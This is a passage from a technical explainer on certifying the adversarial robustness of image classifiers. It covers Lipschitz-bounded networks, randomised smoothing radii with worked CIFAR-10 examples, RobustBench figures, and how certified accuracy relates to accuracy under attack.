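*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks transformers above most convolutional networks on a measure of how much they rely on different spatial frequencies in an image. This measure may help explain robustness, but it doesn't test networks against attacks. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that transformers lost much more accuracy than convolutional networks when small perturbations changed the phases of an image's frequencies. Which design is more robust can therefore depend on the perturbation as well as the training.

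Changes within one family of designs also tend to have modest effects. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 71.07% for a redesigned WideResNet-70-16 and 70.69% for the original, both of which used 50 million generated images. In another pair of entries, using more and better generated images raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 from 60.73% to 67.31%.

### Limiting how fast the logits can change

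Some designs come with a certificate, which no stronger attack can overturn. One method limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the logits f have a constant L in the L2 norm, then for any change δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

This limits how fast a margin can shrink. Let m be the correct class's logit minus that of another class. An attacker can reduce m by lowering the correct logit and raising the other. For a given total L2 change in the logits, the fastest way is to move each by the same amount in opposite directions. If each moves by a, the margin changes by 2a while the vector of logits moves by √2a. The margin therefore changes by at most √2 times the change in the logits:

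|change in m| ≤ √2L‖δ‖₂.

The prediction can't change as long as every margin stays positive. If m is the smallest margin, the network is certain to keep its prediction for every perturbation shorter than

r = m / (√2L).

With a margin of m = 0.8 and L = 1, the radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, which is enough to certify the image at the common CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5. Rescaling the logits can make a gradient attack fail, but it can't increase this radius. For example, multiplying all the logits by 1,000 would multiply both m and L by 1,000 and leave the radius unchanged.

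A useful value for L is hard to find. For a matrix, L is the largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU, L is 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the network, but this bound can be very large. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each have a combined bound of about 58, which would reduce the radius in the example to less than 0.01. Designers therefore limit the constants during training, for example by using matrices that preserve the length of every input.

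The product can also greatly overstate L. Suppose one layer multiplies two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has a constant of 1, so the product is 1, but together the layers multiply both inputs by 0.1. The product is ten times too large, which makes the certified radius ten times too small, so a small certified radius doesn't prove that an attack exists.

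Bilinear networks have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because the gradient of a quadratic score, 2Qx, grows with x. A tester can obtain a finite constant by limiting the inputs to valid pixel values. For a single bilinear layer, solving for the nearest decision boundary, as described earlier, gives a more precise certificate.

### Certifying a vote over noisy images

Randomised smoothing can certify robustness without limiting the network's weights. It runs any classifier on many noisy copies of an image and chooses the class with the most votes. In 2019, Cohen and others proved a tight L2 guarantee for this method with Gaussian noise.

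Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the original classifier gives the winning class with probability p₁ and every other class with probability at most p₂, the smoothed prediction stays the same within

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) and Φ⁻¹(p₂) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

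To see where this number comes from, suppose there are two classes separated by a flat decision boundary, and the original image is 0.64 from it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is 1.28 standard deviations, so 90% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side. If an attacker moves the image straight to the boundary, half the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. Cohen and others' theorem shows that no other boundary shape that keeps 90% of the original image's noisy copies on the correct side can make the vote change after a smaller move.

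The tester doesn't know the classifier's true probabilities and has to estimate them from samples. Suppose 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same class. The one-sided 99.9% lower confidence bound on that class's true probability is about 0.87. Taking the other class's probability as at most 0.13 gives a radius of about 0.56 instead of 0.64. More samples make the estimate more precise but require more forward passes.

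The number of samples also limits the radius a tester can certify. At the same confidence level and with σ = 0.5, the maximum is about 1.2 if all 1,000 copies agree and about 1.9 if all 100,000 do. Increasing σ can increase the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius in the example. Developers therefore usually train the original classifier on noisy images.

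A defence that only adds noise doesn't automatically have this guarantee, because the certificate applies to the vote and requires a valid estimate of the probabilities. RobustBench's general rules exclude randomised defences, but it cites Cohen and others' method as an example of a defence with a concrete guarantee.

### Reading a certified accuracy

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction will stay the same, so a wrong prediction can have one too. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the images that are both classified correctly and certified at the required radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy under an attack on the same images is an upper bound.

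The two bounds can be very close. One small convolutional network from 2020 has a certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about the same as the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network keeps under attack, but it provides a guarantee that adversarial training doesn't. Its scores don't show the limit of what newer certified methods can achieve.

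Certified accuracies are comparable only when they use the same norm and radius. On CIFAR-10, the L2 radius of 0.57 from the Lipschitz example guarantees robustness to L-infinity attacks only up to about 2.6/255, so it can't replace a test at the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255.

A certificate also doesn't cover changes that look minor to people but have a large norm. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, each with three colour values. The L2 norm of that change is √96, or about 9.8, which is more than 17 times the radius of 0.57. Rotations, blur and changes in lighting can also fall outside the region. The network may handle these changes correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence that it will.
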